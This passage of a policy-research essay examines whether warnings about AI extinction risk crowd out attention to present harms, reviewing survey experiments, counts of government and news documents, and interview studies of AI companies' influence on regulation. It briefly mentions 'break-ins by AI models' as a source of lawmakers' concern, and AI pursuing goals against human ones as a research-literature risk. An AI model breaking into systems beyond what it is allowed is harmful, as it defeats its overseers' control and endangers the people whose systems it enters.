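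Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, and Anthropic later announced that he would become its first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the job influenced the report, which warned against the kind of size threshold that Anthropic favoured. But people who worry about regulatory capture have long been concerned about those who help write an industry's rules and then join a company that must obey them.

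The two readings are compatible if Anthropic is willing to be inspected but doesn't want officials to have much power to stop it. It supported published frameworks, incident reports and frequent outside evaluations, and it resisted early enforcement in both 2024 and 2026. But its federal draft would have weakened even the inspections, by letting evaluators certify themselves and by overriding stricter state rules. If the revised bill lets Massachusetts keep its own standards for evaluators, as Cimino's reply implies it should, that would be a reason to think the first draft was careless; otherwise, the advocates' explanation will be hard to reject.

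## Studies of crowding out and of industry influence

In the seven cases, companies and officials borrowed arguments about distraction, but no single case can show whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another. Political scientists have tested this on the public, and other researchers have counted how often newspapers and governments mention each kind of risk. Researchers have also studied how AI companies influence policy, but much less research covers whether they change the wording of laws.

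### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, ran the most direct test of crowding out. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. All three were preregistered, meaning the hypotheses were recorded before data collection. The first was in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

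One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant each would be. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi had asked a vaguer question about what AI would "cause or be capable of causing". They came to think that this mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the third experiment they asked all three questions.

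The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The P values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

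| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | Not asked | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not replicate this result. Judging by its unadjusted P value, the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, so the effect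 could differ between the two countries.

These results are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction charge, that frightening stories about the future make people care less about biased software. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures. Participants could rate both dangers as very serious, but a committee chair with limited time has to choose which bills to hear. Participants also read five headlines in one sitting, while members of Congress heard about extinction for months from people who wanted particular laws.

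Hoes made a careful claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, was less careful, saying that Hoes had checked the claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the experiments better, counting them as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

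Other surveys suggest that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who strongly agreed that AI spreads false information had a 56% probability of fearing that it would become uncontrollable. General anxiety about technology could explain this correlation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%. People who attend such an event are not typical, but the result shows that discussing existential risk can change minds quickly, which is an assumption behind the distraction charge.

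### What newspapers and governments discuss

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk accounted for 7% of the news articles it counted, compared with 13% for discrimination and 14% for privacy. The share for existential risk was 9% in right-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that when right-leaning outlets covered the safety and failures of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction. An American legislator's impression of which risk dominates the news may therefore depend partly on which outlets they read.

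Two studies have counted the risks mentioned in government documents, using the same list of 24 risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covered 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covered reports by AI committees in 18 states and compared them with the research literature behind the list. The table gives the share of documents that mention each risk.

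| Risk | Federal documents | State committee reports | Research literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 13% | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 12% | 50% | 17% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 44% | 41% |
| Concentration of power | 3% | 16% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 16% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 18% | 11% | 25% |
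| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 6% | 0% | 48% |

In the states, the AI ethics camp's concerns were far more prominent than the AI safety camp's. None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, though nearly half of the research literature did. This is the danger that critics of the AI safety camp most often call science fiction. If talk of extinction had taken over the states' agenda, these reports should show some sign of it.

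The federal figures are less reassuring for the ethics camp. Dangerous capabilities and weapons were each mentioned more often than discrimination, and the concentration of power was hardly mentioned. But defence is a federal responsibility, and national security appeared in 61% of the documents, so the federal government would probably have written about cyberattacks and weapons even without a campaign about extinction. Hung and colleagues also left out most laws that apply to everyone, including the civil-rights laws that already cover much discrimination by software. When federal documents did mention discrimination, 43% of them set out detailed measures against it, the same share as for cyberattacks and weapons.

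Neither count can show crowding out, because that is a change over time. Evidence for it would be attention to discrimination falling as attention to catastrophe rose, or at least growing more slowly than it otherwise would have. The closest thing to such a record covers companies and researchers. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the technical documents of leading AI developers from 2022 to 2025 for words associated with each risk. Discrimination and hate speech were a main topic throughout, while cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Discrimination also stayed near the top of the risks discussed in papers at the main AI conferences.

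So attention to dangerous capabilities grew without pushing discrimination out of the documents. But a keyword search doesn't show whether a company worked on a problem for a year or only wrote a paragraph about it, and the documents that set binding commitments may differ from the ones that describe a product. Chalkidis and Søgaard were more worried about risks that are neither camp's main concern. They found that ten of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 were about threats to thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots.

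Leach analysed the six Senate hearings on AI that Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and offered a different explanation for the neglect of present harms. Leach concluded that optimism had sidelined them. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI would bring future benefits, that it could not be stopped, and that American companies needed to lead. Sam Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat.

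Leach did not count mentions of each harm, and another reader might sort the testimony differently. But Leach identifies a competitor for attention that is easy to overlook in the quarrel between the camps. The belief that AI is unstoppable also worked against the safety camp, since Blumenthal dismissed a pause in development by saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

### How companies influence AI policy

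For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy specialists, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They approached no one who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A law that companies wanted is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest, nor is a harmful law that no company sought.

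The interviewer showed each specialist a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the most common answers.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies take part in policymaking directly, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who advise policymakers | 10 |
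| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to prestigious people in the industry | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting, the most common answer, is also the channel that the distraction charge describes. A company does not have to defeat a bill on the danger that matters if it has persuaded the committee to discuss the wrong one. But the figures show what the specialists believed, not how much any channel achieved. Lobbying leaves records and agenda-setting mostly doesn't, so the specialists may have been giving their best guess.

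Most of the specialists did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the companies' influence. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas the critics of licensing in 2023 had feared strict rules that kept out competitors. One specialist gave the example of moving duties from the developers of models to the businesses that use them, which IBM and Meta had been advocating in Washington. Some also worried that regulation would emphasise certain goals at the expense of others, which is closer to what the ethics camp feared.

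The interviews took place before the veto of SB 1047, the moratorium and the super PACs, so the interviewees might be less relaxed now. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' control over regulation and public debate as a significant threat to the rule of law.

Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from business figures who stood to gain from making them, citing Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun among others. A post on LessWrong calls it *Reverse Regulatory Capture* when an industry complains about capture in order to prevent regulation. A complaint made for that reason could still be right.

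Participation in policymaking is easier to measure than influence over it. New Jersey's AI committee said the state should prioritize underserved communities, but Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outsiders who advised it came from industry and only three from civic groups. Across the 18 states, the committees' reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. Companies may have caused that emphasis, but a governor who sets up a committee partly to attract investment would probably get a similar report without their involvement.

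### Comparing what companies asked for with what the law says

A more convincing study of influence would compare companies' requests with successive drafts of a law. No one seems to have done this systematically for the EU's AI Act or any American state's AI law. Campaigners and journalists have compared individual passages, as Corporate Europe Observatory did when it found identical requests from Google and Microsoft, but they naturally look for the requests that succeeded.

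The closest academic work concerns US federal agencies, which must consider public comments before they issue a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information to test whether companies dominate by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture agencies through information. However, companies with good lobbyists may not need to cite evidence in their comments, and the study did not measure what agencies did with the comments.

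Tran and colleagues also review research on that question from outside AI. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Others, which use computers to compare large numbers of comments with the final rules, find weak connections at best. A study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited a comment only to reject it, partly to protect themselves in court.

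The phrase that Gavin Newsom's veto message shares with Zoe Lofgren's letter is therefore weak evidence that the letter influenced him. Comparing wording can also miss influence, because a lawmaker can follow a lobbyist's advice without repeating its language.

A match between a request and a law is also weak evidence of influence. Anyone relying on a computer comparison of the European developers' requests with the next draft of the code would have given the developers all the credit for making discrimination an optional item, although the drafters had already raised the idea.

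### The distraction charge, premise by premise

Most people who make the distraction charge do so in a sentence or two, so it is hard to say exactly what would prove them wrong. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument from articles and interviews, including a *Nature* editorial of June 2023. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but they set out their reasoning clearly enough for others to check. Their version runs as follows:

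1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislation on future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

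The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Swoboda and colleagues doubt all four effects and the second premise.

Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the fear of AI, and this is the simpler explanation. Talk of extinction may also have increased investment, but nobody has shown by how much.

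On executives, they note that powerful industries have always dominated debates about their own regulation, usually by playing down the risks, as tobacco companies did. The claim about self-regulation also fits 2023 badly, when Altman was asking for government licences.

Swoboda and colleagues argue less persuasively against the third effect. They point out that Google apologised for biased images from its Gemini model, and that OpenAI allegedly used contracts to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. But a company can apologise for a present failure and still prefer to be regulated for future ones. In 2023 OpenAI preferred strict rules on future models to strict rules on the models it already had, which supports the critics more than Swoboda and colleagues allow. It does not support a claim about AI companies in general, since Meta was steering discussion the other way.

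Their answer on political leaders is out of date. They cited actions from 2023 and 2024, including Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the deepfake laws he signed, and President Biden's executive order, which covered bias and fraud. The main federal proposals of December 2026 were all about frontier models, so the critics' description of legislation is more accurate now than when they gave it. But by then the break-ins by AI models had given lawmakers reasons for concern that did not depend on talk of extinction. California also passed a law that year on present harms to workers.

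Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum. Someone who starts to worry about extinction may also take an interest in AI's other dangers. They concede that there could be some trade-offs, for example over whether to spend effort on removing bias from training data. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, a philosopher similarly asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People can care about both, and the experiments suggest that they do. However, bills need legislative time, which is more limited than concern.

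Their version of the argument is also easier to refute than it needs to be. It claims four effects at once, so it fails if any one of them is false, but a critic needs only one route from talk of extinction to weaker rules. A more modest version would be harder to dismiss:

1. Lawmakers have limited time for AI.
2. Talk of extinction leads them to spend some of it on catastrophic risk.
3. Without that talk, they would have spent some of the same time on present harms.
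4. Therefore, the talk takes some time away from present harms.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is the crux, and it concerns what lawmakers would have done without the alarm about extinction. They might have spent the time on taxes or another subject unrelated to AI. They might even have spent less time on present harms, if that alarm was what interested them in AI. Even if the third premise is true, the lost time matters only if a rule would otherwise have passed. California's discrimination bill of 2023 failed even though it had no frontier safety bill to compete with.

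### What talk of extinction is worth to companies

A company can gain from talk of extinction even if that talk distracts nobody. Besides publicity and regulatory advantages, Bristow and colleagues mention that it helps with recruitment, because work on a technology that might end the world sounds important, and with investment, because investors put money into powerful technology. News organisations gain readers. Academics who sincerely fear catastrophe may therefore help companies without meaning to. Some researchers in the ethics camp want the safety camp to admit this, whether or not the fear is justified.

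That seems a reasonable request, but the suggested benefits are mostly plausible rather than measured, and they don't account for the costs. Swoboda and colleagues think a company that frightened people on purpose would be taking a risk, because frightened policymakers may regulate it now. OpenAI was in roughly that position in 2024, when it opposed a California bill aimed at dangers its chief executive had described to the Senate. Meta's use of talk about present harms suggests that such talk can have commercial value too, but that value doesn't show that either argument changed a law.

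### What a better study would need

To find out whether the split weakened a law, a researcher would need to estimate what would have happened without the split. If one bill lost six of its ten main duties after opponents called it a distraction, and a similar bill lost five after the same lobbying without that argument, the argument's estimated effect would be one duty, not six. Real pairs like this are hard to find. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor, who vetoed the first and signed the second. But SB 53 required less of companies and followed a report from the governor's own experts, so the difference in outcome can't be attributed to a change in the argument. Comparing provisions within one bill might work better, if opponents called some of them a distraction and objected to others only because of cost.

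The researcher would also need every dated draft and a record of the letters and meetings that preceded it. California and the EU published enough drafts to show roughly when a duty disappeared. Lobbying papers are less complete, and they often become public only when somebody requests them or a register requires their disclosure. A fair study would include the changes lobbyists sought but didn't get, since leaving them out would make lobbyists look more powerful than they are. It would also have to check whether the drafters were already considering a change before lobbyists asked for it.

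Evidence of what decision-makers read and believed at the time is the hardest to obtain. Staff memos, emails and early drafts of a veto message would be more useful than the published message, which officials write partly to defend a decision they have already made. Interviews with staff would also help, although people tend to remember the more respectable reasons for a decision.

An experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers have already surveyed officials about AI, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports results from 2022 and 2023. Researchers could give legislative staff different briefings, some with warnings about extinction and some without, then ask them to divide ten hours of committee time among a frontier safety bill, a discrimination bill and several bills unrelated to AI. Staff would have to take time from one bill to give more to another,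 whereas participants in the Zurich experiments could rate everything highly.
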